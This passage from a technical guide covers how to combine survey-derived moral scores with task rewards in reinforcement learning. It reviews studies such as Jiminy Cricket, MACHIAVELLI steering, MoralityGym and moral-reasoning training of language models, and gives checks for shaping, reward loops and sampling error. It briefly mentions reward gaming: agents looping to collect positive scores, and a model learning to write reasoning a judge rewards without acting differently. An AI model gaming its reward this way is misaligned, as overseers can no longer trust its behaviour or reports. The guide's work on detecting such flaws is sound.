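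None of these tasks used data from real people. Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour with programs that followed the same rules Wu and Lin later used to score the agent, such as avoiding quiet babies 95% of the time. The experiments therefore test whether the bonus can teach the agent a rule that is clearly present in the data. Records of real drivers might include speeding as well as care to avoid cats. Wu and Lin also report each method at its best settings, including the best bonus sizes, and don't give the thresholds they used.

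### Lowering the reward or overruling the choice

A designer can also use the moral score when the agent picks an action, without changing the reward, which is called policy shaping. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) compared policy shaping with changing the reward in 25 commercial text adventure games, in which a player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles.

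The moral scores came from a classifier, a language model trained on short scenarios with human moral labels. The classifier took each possible action as a sentence beginning with "I" and estimated how immoral it was. Any action that scored above a threshold counted as immoral. In the reward version, the agent lost 0.5 reward each time it took such an action. In the policy-shaping version, the program subtracted 10 from an immoral action's Q-value when the agent was choosing, which in effect banned the action.

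To measure the results, students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking morally relevant events and rating each one's severity from 1 to 3. An agent's immorality is the total severity of its harmful acts towards others in an episode. The researchers also ran both versions with these marks instead of the classifier, to test how well they would work with a perfect moral score.

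| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| No moral score | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, students' marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the classifier, policy shaping cut immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%. The text also puts the number of games in which immorality fell at 23 of 25, but the paper's table shows 22.) Better moral scores helped both methods a great deal. The classifier was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions, so these figures reflect the language models of 2021 as much as the methods.

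Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that reward shaping is less effective than policy shaping, but they used a penalty of 0.5 for reward shaping and 10 for policy shaping. For the delivery robot, a penalty of 0.5 for entering the crowd would lower the short route's return from 9 to 8.5 and leave it optimal. A penalty of 10 would lower it to −1 and send the robot down the back streets, whether the designer subtracted it from the reward or from the Q-value at the depot. A fair comparison would try several penalty sizes for each method. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a reward penalty has a basic advantage because it can depend on what an action leads to, while policy shaping has to judge the action beforehand.

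Another version used the classifier's probability directly, without a threshold, so that doubtful actions lost a little value and clearly bad ones lost more. Immorality was 2.42 and the agent's share of the points dropped to 3.08%, both worse than with the threshold. A survey average is also a graded score. If it contains as much error as the classifier's output, many small, mistaken penalties could interfere with the task without preventing much harm.

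These agents all earned under 4% of the points, so their behavior is weak evidence of how an optimal player would act under a moral penalty. A player who wanted all the points would have to do some bad things. Walkthroughs by human experts have an immorality score of 14.12, and the students marked 17.2% of the point-earning actions in them as immoral. The students also marked acts that could be justified overall, so a lower score doesn't always mean better conduct.

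Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, multiplied the task reward by a moral score instead of adding the score to it. They trained a classifier on descriptions of behaviour from *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. The classifier gave each action one score for being acceptable and another for being unacceptable. They multiplied one agent's task reward by the first score, and another agent's by the difference between the two scores.

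A drawback of multiplying the task reward by the moral score is that the moral score has no effect when the task reward is 0. The delivery robot earns a task reward of 0 for entering the crowd and for helping with the shopping, so the respondents' objection to entering the crowd and their approval of helping would not change its reward.

Something similar seems to have happened in Clerk World, one of three small text-based worlds in the study. The agent works in a post office and earns rewards for stamping forms. It can stop to help customers or a coworker, but each time it does, it loses the reward for one form. Agents with a multiplied reward almost never helped. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the moral reward was too small to make up for the lost rewards. Under their formula, though, helping that earns no task reward earns no moral reward either, however large the score.

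In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robbers, or take a longer path on which it does the informant a favour and persuades the robbers to surrender. Both paths lead to the task's rewards, so here the multiplier can change which path is worth more. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned the violent path, while the two trained on multiplied rewards took the peaceful one almost every time. All three reached the maximum task score. Much as in the robot's choice between the crowd and the back streets, the only drawback of the better-behaved path is that it takes longer. The world is small enough to work out whether the optimal policy changed too, but the paper compares only what the agents learned.

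A third agent, which used policy shaping, kept the ordinary task reward, but before each choice it multiplied its preference score for every action by the action's moral score. In Clerk World it helped far more often than the other agents but reached only about 40% of the highest task score the researchers observed. Helping doesn't explain the whole loss. The researchers note that the agent's task reward fell later in training without any increase in good deeds.

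One possible cause is multiplying preference scores by moral scores, because preference scores can be negative. If two actions both have a preference of −1 and their moral scores are 2 and 0.5, the products are −2 and −0.5, so the morally better action gets the lower score. The classifier was also unreliable in these worlds. On average, it rated annoying one's teammates as more acceptable than walking south. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and in Superhero World one agent behaved well with two sets of descriptions but mixed good and bad acts with the third.

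A designer can also apply policy shaping after training has finished. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, did this with ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for harms such as deception, theft and killing. They first trained an agent for points alone. Separately, they trained a classifier for each type of harm on other games, using labels on which crowd workers agreed. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. When the agent plays, it picks actions with probability

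(1 − α) × its own probability + α × the classifier's probability,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the classifier prefers actions that avoid the chosen harm. The reward stays the same throughout, so the policy that is optimal for it stays the same too, and only the agent's behaviour changes.

The researchers compared the result with an older method that subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of harmful actions during training. Violations in this table are scaled so that a random player's equal 100.

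| Agent | Share of available points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98% | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.67% | 162.05 |
| Penalty on Q-values during training | 27.65% | 105.70 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100.1 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9% | 94.7 |
| Choices based on the correct labels | 13.1% | 82.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues report that their method beats the older one on ethical behaviour. Its total violations are slightly lower, but the agent gives up many more points. The agent with the training-time penalty kept 93% of the points that the unrestricted agent earned and lost most of its extra violations. The steered agent with α = 0.5 reduced violations by a further 5.6 but kept only 53% of the points. At α = 1, it scored no better than a random player because it ignored everything it had learned about the game.

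The method is better than the training-time penalty at reducing a single harm. Steering fully against killing reduced killing to 50, compared with 102 for the penalty. Steering also needs no retraining, so a designer could change α soon after a complaint. However, when the researchers steered the better-behaved agent towards harm, its deception and killing rose almost to the level of the agent trained for points alone.

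Mixing probabilities would work badly for the delivery robot. If its own policy entered the crowded square with probability 0.9 and the classifier's policy did so with probability 0.1, then at α = 0.5 the robot would choose its route at random and go through the square on half of its deliveries.

### Scores from norms, formulas and judges

Among these studies, *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, February 2026) uses the term closest in form to R + λM. One of its baseline learners maximises the task reward minus λ times a moral cost. The benchmark has 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. An agent gains 100 for reaching its goal, loses 1 per step, and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. It can push bystanders and pull levers to divert trolleys.

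The penalty comes from a ranked list of norms that the researchers wrote, drawing on moral philosophy and psychology. Each norm has a weight large enough to outweigh all the norms below it. In their main example, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing and three if it pulls a lever. If the agent pushes a bystander onto the track, only the bystander dies. The first norm might forbid harming somebody personally, with a weight of 200, and the second might require minimising deaths, with a weight of 1. The agent is penalised only once per episode for breaking an event norm such as the first.

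Rosen and colleagues compared five learners in 14 combinations of scenario and ranking, using a morality score from 0 to 1. The learner with the moral cost in its reward scored highest in all 14, between 0.786 and 0.996. The same algorithm trained on the task reward alone scored between 0.019 and 0.520. Constrained policy optimisation, which maximises the task reward while trying to keep the moral cost under a limit, scored between 0.470 and 0.906.

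Those large differences show that simply subtracting a penalty can work well. But the same ranked norms determine both the training penalty and the final score, so the highest-scoring learner was trained directly on the criteria used to score it. The main results also leave out how much task reward each learner gave up.

The score is hard to interpret. In the lever example, pulling the lever scores 200.4/201, or 0.997, and doing nothing scores 200/201, or 0.995. Because of how the norms are ranked, two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002. A similar effect probably explains why an agent that acts at random scores 0.955 in one of the self-sacrifice scenarios, where the task-only learner scores 0.192. A random agent can do well on the top norm without regard for people, by seldom breaking it.

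A small weight difference can also make a norm ineffective in training. If the designer doesn't rescale the penalties and applies the penalty for deaths only once, pulling the lever lowers that penalty by 0.4λ compared with doing nothing. If pulling it takes an extra step, which adds a penalty of 1, λ must be above 2.5 before the agent has a reason to save two people. In some scenarios pulling the lever may add no penalty, because an episode continues until every trolley has stopped and an agent with time to spare can pull it on the way. Then even a tiny λ would be enough, as with the tied routes to the milk.

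Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object to the usual practice of setting reward values like 200 and 1 by trial and error. They suggest taking moral rewards from mathematical models that experts already use. In one of their grid worlds, a drone chooses a route for dropping emergency aid, and its reward depends on a published model that uses a region's wealth, area and population to predict deaths, people affected and damage. In another, an ecological model predicts how much a drone will disturb the animals below. Rigley and colleagues report that rewards from models gave better and more consistent results than rewards they had tuned by hand.

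Using a model still leaves open where zero should lie on the reward scale. Rigley and colleagues shifted the disaster rewards below zero to keep the drone from circling the neediest places forever and collecting reward on every pass. This works, but it also means that every extra stop lowers the drone's total reward. The model also doesn't determine how to weight its predictions against other rewards. In the aid example, the three predictions are multiplied together, and their constant terms alone give a product of about 3.6 trillion, while the reward for reaching the destination is 50.

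In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (September 2026), Singh trained three language models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or to betray each other. The reward was the game's payoff plus 0.5 times a score for the quality of the model's moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that score, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. For comparison, Singh trained other copies of the models on either the payoff alone or the payoff plus a moral reward for the chosen move.

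After training, Singh gave the models 200 questions from ETHICS, the collection of scenarios with human moral labels that Hendrycks and colleagues used. He also gave them 30 short stories, each with four possible actions, and scored the actions for harm, deception and similar faults, with lower scores being better.

| Training of the largest model (27 billion parameters) | Agreement with human labels | Fault score in stories |
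|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.048 |
| Payoff alone | 77.5% | 0.046 |
| Payoff plus reward for moral moves | 66.5% | 0.035 |
| Payoff plus reward for moral reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 |

The moral rewards made the largest model choose slightly better actions in the stories, but lowered the agreement between its moral judgements and people's by 11.5 percentage points. Singh confirms that this drop comes from changed answers, not garbled ones. A designer who checked only the model's actions would have missed it. In the two smaller models, agreement barely changed or rose slightly. The improvement in actions is small for a set of 30 stories, but the largest model's drop in agreement was measured on 200 questions and is too large to dismiss easily.

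The game was a weak test of a tradeoff. The opponent copied the model's previous move, and against such an opponent cooperation usually pays best in the long run anyway. The largest model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds before training, so the payoff and the moral term were mostly recommending the same move. Singh also warns that a model can learn to write the kind of reasoning the judge likes without acting any differently. (Most of the paper is about resistance to instructions to play an amoral character, which moral rewards improved and random rewards did not.)

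### Ratings as the whole reward

Wynn and colleagues ran a bandit experiment with 50 actions, offered ten at a time, in which the agent's only reward was the average rating real people gave each action. Because there was no task reward, there was no earlier optimal policy for the ratings to change. The experiment measured how many bad choices the agent made before it learned the ratings.

The agent in Wynn and colleagues' study uses Thompson sampling: it draws a random estimate of each action's reward from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tries actions it is unsure about. The study also analysed mathematically what happens when the agent and people disagree about which actions are similar. In a simplified case, mistakes about how new actions resemble the rated ones do more damage than equally large mistakes about how the rated ones resemble each other.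 For a survey designer, this suggests first checking whether an unfamiliar situation is like the ones respondents saw.

But the experiment cannot reveal a loop, because each choice is a complete task. Each action is among the ten on offer a fifth of the time, so an ideal agent takes the top-rated action about 200 times in 1,000 choices. This repetition is correct, whereas the delivery robot fails at its job when it keeps picking up the same shopping.

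Delayed tradeoffs are missing for the same reason. The agent can't reach a position where every remaining action is bad, and the discount factor doesn't affect its best choice. The self-driving-car study by Mbrice and colleagues did combine two rewards, but it has the same limitation.

A researcher could turn the delivery into a one-step task by offering the robot a list of complete routes. This experiment would still give the correct critical weight between the crowd and the back streets, 2.85. But the robot could choose only from the listed routes, so it could not choose to help for ever unless the researcher had thought to include that option.

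## Checking a survey term before it is used

A designer can find many of a survey term's faults before training by running an ordinary planning algorithm on a small version of the task. The checks below start with algebra and end with a second survey.

### Looking for a potential

A potential-based survey term cannot change the optimal policy, so the designer should first rule that form out. The test is to look for a potential Φ that satisfies

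M = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

on every transition. Each transition gives one linear equation, and the unknowns are the potentials of the states.

For the delivery robot, the designer can start at the door, where Φ is 0, and work backwards. Every step on the long route scores 0, so every square on it, including the depot, needs a potential of 0. On the short route, the step from the crowd to the door scores 0, so Φ(crowd) = 0. The step from the depot into the crowd then gives −0.6 = 0.9 × 0 − Φ(depot), so Φ(depot) = 0.6. The depot cannot have both potentials, so no potential function fits the survey term, and the term can change the robot's behaviour.

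The equations along a route add up to Φ(start) = −(survey return), so two routes from the same state with different survey returns rule out a potential. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove the converse, that a bounded potential exists if all endless runs from the same state have the same return. They treat the end of a task as a state the agent stays in forever. With a reward of 0 for staying, this forces the final potential to be 0. A designer who left it free could get the wrong answer, because Φ(door) = −3.90 and Φ(depot) = −2.56 satisfy the equations on both routes if we ignore waiting.

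Jenner and colleagues also give a local test, which compares pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end. If the robot waits at the depot and then enters the crowd, its discounted score is −0.54. If it enters first and then waits there, the score is −0.6. The difference of 0.06 rules out a potential. But if the robot couldn't wait, its map would have no such pairs, and the survey term would pass the test automatically. Passing is proof of a potential only if any two moves out of a state can lead to a common square one step later.

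A survey term that fails the test has no potential. Ng and colleagues proved that such a term can change the optimal policies, but their proof allowed any transitions, including jumps between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues show that even on a known map, the term changes the optimal policies for some task, provided the agent could have a separate action for each move out of a state. That task need not be the robot's own, which is why the robot still drives through the crowd at λ = 1.

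A term can also fail the check because of its values on transitions the agent can never reach, which don't matter. Skalse and colleagues show that a change of reward shifts the return of every possible run from the start by the same constant if and only if it consists of potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state, plus any changes on unreachable transitions. The designer should therefore leave unreachable transitions out of the check.

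Scores that depend on an action's outcome can cause another false alarm. Suppose the square is equally likely to be crowded or empty, and the robot loses 0.6 if it is crowded and gains 0.6 if it is empty. The equations fail, but the average score is 0, so no policy's expected return changes. *STARC* (2023), a framework for measuring how much reward functions differ, first removes both potential shaping and this kind of redistribution between outcomes. For the test here, it is enough to average both sides of each equation over the possible next states.

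### Separating the part that cannot matter

Even if no potential Φ fits the survey term M exactly, a least-squares fit finds the closest one by minimising the sum of the squared differences between M and γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Jenner and colleagues treat the shaping reward as a gradient, the discounted change in potential from one state to the next. They prove that every reward function on a finite map splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder at right angles to all gradients. The gradient is potential-based shaping, so the designer could remove it. The remainder has the same effect on behaviour as the original term, and is the smallest term that does, measured by its sum of squares.

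Here is the split for the robot's two routes, leaving out waiting and keeping the door's potential at 0.

| Step | Survey term | Removable part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to crowd | −0.6 | −0.475 | −0.125 |
| Crowd to door | 0 | +0.112 | −0.112 |
| Back streets, step 1 | 0 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Back streets, step 2 | 0 | −0.112 | +0.112 |
| Back streets, step 3 | 0 | −0.101 | +0.101 |
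| Back streets, step 4 | 0 | −0.091 | +0.091 |

With discounting, the removable part adds −0.374 to both routes. The remainder gives the short route −0.226 and the long route +0.374. The gap between the routes is still 0.6, so the critical weight is still 2.85.

About 79% of the survey term's sum of squares is in the removable part, but the other 21% accounts for the term's entire effect on the route. A small remainder therefore doesn't mean that the term will have little effect. The split also depends on how heavily the fit weights each transition, and Jenner and colleagues say the designer has to choose these weights. If the four back-street steps count ten times as much as the others, the remainder gives the two routes −0.515 and +0.085, which is again a gap of 0.6.

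The decomposition is more useful for comparing two versions of a survey term. If we again ignore waiting, scores of −0.6 for entering the crowd and −0.667 for leaving it differ only by a potential. They have the same remainder, so the designer doesn't need to know which one the questionnaire measured.

For tasks with too many states to list, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses a neural network to represent the potential. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) instead compares rewards by removing potential shaping with a fixed formula and then measuring how strongly the results correlate. Correlation ignores scale, so this method would rate M and 10M as identical, even though multiplying the survey term by ten could change the robot's route.

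### Solving a small version at many weights

The next check is to find the exact solution to a small version of the task for a range of weights. For each weight, the designer should record the task return, the survey return and the route. It also helps to record how much higher the best route scores than the other one.

| Weight | Best route | Task return | Survey return | Lead over the other route |
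|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crowd | 9 | −0.6 | 1.71 |
| 2 | Crowd | 9 | −0.6 | 0.51 |
| 2.8 | Crowd | 9 | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| 3 | Back streets | 7.29 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Back streets | 7.29 | 0 | 1.29 |

At λ = 3, the return for the back streets is only 0.09 higher, a difference of about 1%, so 3 is a poor weight to train with even if the designer is sure of the −0.6.

An evenly spaced sweep can miss a policy that is optimal only over a narrow range of weights λ. When the designer used the raw codes 1 to 5 as scores, the back streets were best only between 0.294 and 0.370. A sweep in steps of 0.25 would go straight from a robot that drives through the crowd to one that never leaves the depot. The designer can instead calculate the weight at which two neighbouring policies tie and solve the task again there. Driving through the crowd and staying in the depot tie at λ = 9 / 25.5 = 0.353, where each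 returns 10.59. The back streets return 10.93 at that weight, so solving the task there finds them. Repeating this until no tie reveals a better policy finds every weight at which the optimal policy changes.

The sweep covers only what the small version contains, so that version should include every action with a positive score, the ways the agent can repeat it, and at least one way to delay the end of the task. Solving the task with the back streets closed or made one step longer is also useful, since the real neighbourhood will change.

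### Searching for loops and delays

The designer can look for loops directly by removing the task reward and solving for the policy with the highest survey return from each state. If that policy never finishes the job and its survey return is positive, it will become optimal at a high enough weight. For the robot with the shopping, this policy is the helping loop, which has a survey return of 4.21. Comparing the loop with the delivery policies shows that it becomes optimal at a weight of 1.87.

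Adding up the scores around each cycle also works, but the sum has to be discounted. A bump rated −0.75 followed by help rated +0.8 comes to +0.05 without discounting, so the cycle appears to gain reward, but with γ = 0.9 it comes to −0.03. The designer should also compare episode lengths across the policies in the sweep. A sudden increase may come from a sensible detour, but it can also mean that neutral steps score above zero.

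In larger tasks, the designer has to start from runs that an agent has produced. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critical review of reward functions, suggests taking a run with some undesirable behaviour, changing it just enough to remove the behaviour, and comparing the two returns. Suppose that at λ = 3 a partly trained robot helps ten times and then delivers by the back streets, for a return of 11.98. With one round of helping removed, the return is 11.83, so the extra round increases the return. This test depends on somebody noticing the behaviour. Bahrpeyma recommends testing for profitable cycles and for non-zero potentials at the end of a task, but lists automatically checking reward programs that language models write as an open problem.

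### Resampling the respondents

The calculations so far treat the survey score of −0.6 as exact. If it is the mean of 200 answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error is 0.5 / √200 = 0.035, and the 95% interval runs from −0.67 to −0.53. The critical weight is 1.71 divided by the size of the score, so it could be between about 2.56 and 3.22. A weight of 3 lies inside that range, so sampling error alone could determine which route is optimal.

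The designer can use resampling to estimate how often a different sample of respondents would change the robot's route. She draws 200 respondents at random, with replacement, from the original 200, recalculates the scores and solves the task again. Over a thousand repetitions at λ = 3, the robot would take the back streets about 80% of the time and go through the crowd the rest of the time. She would need nearly 1,100 respondents to narrow the interval enough to exclude 3.

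Choosing another weight is easier. Any weight above 3.22 keeps the robot out of the crowd for every score in the interval. The robot would also take a five-step detour above a weight of 4.07 if the score is exactly −0.6, but that threshold could be as low as 3.64 for other scores in the interval. A designer who wants the robot to take a four-step detour but not a five-step one can use a weight of 3.4, which works for every score in the interval.

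When the survey covers several actions, each draw should keep a respondent's answers together. Suppose the back streets score −0.3 because residents object, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. The critical weight now depends on the difference between the two routes' scores. If people's two answers are unrelated, the interval for the critical weight runs from about 4.3 to 8.5. If people who rate one route harshly tend to rate the other harshly too, with a correlation of 0.8, the interval narrows to between 5.0 and 6.7.

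The designer should also account for respondents who influence each other. If the 200 people came from 40 households of five and everyone in a household gave the same answer, the survey would contain only 40 independent opinions. The designer should then resample households, which widens the robot's original interval to 2.3–3.8. Resampling does not correct for asking the wrong people or coding "bad" as the wrong number. To check those choices, the designer needs separate runs with different groups and codings.

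### Showing people whole deliveries

Ratings of single acts don't show whether people accept the exchange rate between disapproval and deliveries, so the designer should run a second survey about complete courses of behaviour. Respondents need to see the chosen route, how long the parcel takes, how often the robot will make the trip and the rejected alternatives. The designer can take those alternatives from the sweep, including unattractive ones such as never delivering. The designer should ask people who did not take part in the first survey and let them reject every option. If 120 out of 200 prefer the back streets to the crowd, the 95% interval for that share is about 53% to 67%.

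Comparisons like this can expose basic mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published reward functions for which the comparison was possible gave the crash a higher return.

The same review tests attitudes to risk by finding the odds at which a reward function gives a gamble and a safe option the same expected return. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by the review's estimate. Suppose the delivery robot's square is sometimes empty, and the robot has to choose its route before it can see whether it is. An empty short route returns 9, a crowded one returns 7.2 at λ = 3, and the back streets return 7.29. The robot will therefore risk the square if there is more than a 5%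 chance that it is empty. If respondents want it to take that risk only when the chance is at least 50%, λ has to be 5.7.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely a reward function's ordering of pairs of runs matches a person's. The score ranges from −1, when the two orderings differ on every pair, to 1, when they match on every pair. If they match on P pairs and differ on Q, with no ties, the score is (P − Q) / (P + Q). The compared runs should start from the same state, because potential-based shaping can otherwise change how the reward function orders them.

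The score depends heavily on which runs people see. Suppose respondents rank three runs from best to worst: helping once and then taking the back streets, taking the back streets without helping, and going through the crowd. At λ = 3, with no limit on repeated rewards, the returns are 8.30, 7.29 and 7.20 in that order, so the score is 1, the maximum. If the designer adds a fourth run, helping for ever, which respondents rank last and the reward function ranks first, the two rankings disagree on three of the six pairs and the score drops to 0. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of runs, such as runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the small grid world they tested, scores from 12 runs closely tracked scores from 1,200.

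A reward function can also score high despite a serious error, because the score counts every pair equally, while training steers the agent toward the top-ranked run. With ten runs, a reward function that ranks the worst run first and orders the other nine correctly still scores 0.6. The designer should check the top of the ranking separately.

There is some evidence that the score helps designers. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time with the score and 65% without it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score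 and 20% otherwise. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Both studies also used a single ranking as the standard, which came from the task's performance measure in the first and from one of the researchers in the second. Respondents to a moral survey will disagree, and averaging their rankings brings back the problems of averaging their ratings.

### Telling a changed optimum from a learning failure

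When a task is too large to solve exactly, the designer has to measure trained agents to tell whether the survey term has changed the optimal policy or the agents have not finished learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found that only three of eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards reported the return. Without the return, readers can't tell whether a car drove badly because of the reward or because of poor optimisation.

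The most useful comparison is between an agent trained on R alone and one trained on R + λM, with both agents measured on both rewards.

| Agent trained with the survey term | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower task return, higher combined return | The survey term has changed which policy is better |
| Lower task return, lower combined return | The agent trained with the term has not learned its own reward well |
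| Higher task return | The agent trained on the task alone has not reached its optimum |

If a robot trained at λ = 1 takes the back streets, its combined return is 7.29, while the old route would have earned 8.4. The robot has failed to maximize its reward, even though its choice looks considerate. At λ = 3, the same choice would be correct. If both agents drive through the crowd, the designer can't tell from comparing them whether a better route exists. The designer can then start training on R + λM from an agent that already uses the back streets. If that agent keeps using them and earns a higher combined return, the first agent trained on R + λM was stuck on a worse route.

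The removable part of the survey term can be used as another control. If an agent trained on the task reward plus λ times this part avoids the crowd, the cause is incomplete learning. The weight sweep provides a further check, because the survey return of exact solutions never falls as the weight rises. If the return clearly falls across trained agents, at least one of them is far from its optimum.

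Chance differences between training runs can look like effects of the reward. For each set of weights, Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents from different random starts, saved each at five points late in training, and tested every saved version in five episodes. This gives 125 results per set of weights, but from only five independent training runs. Both kinds of agent should get the same amount of tuning. Running the learning algorithm on the small version, where the designer knows the right answer, shows how large a lead the better route needs for the algorithm to find it reliably.

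If early penalties keep the robot at the depot, the designer can start with a small λ and raise it during training, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests for collision penalties. The designer should judge the robot only after it has trained with the final λ.

### What to report

A designer who publishes or deploys an agent with a survey term should report:

- who answered, the exact questions, how the designer coded the answers and which score counts as neutral
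- the task reward, the survey term, the weight, the discount factor, the length of a step and what ends an episode
- the critical weight with its interval, and how often resampling the respondents changed the policy
- task return and survey return separately, for agents trained with and without the term, with the number of training runs and the spread between them
- any loops or delays the search found, and which actions and situations it covered
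- the share of new respondents who endorsed the final behaviour over each alternative they saw
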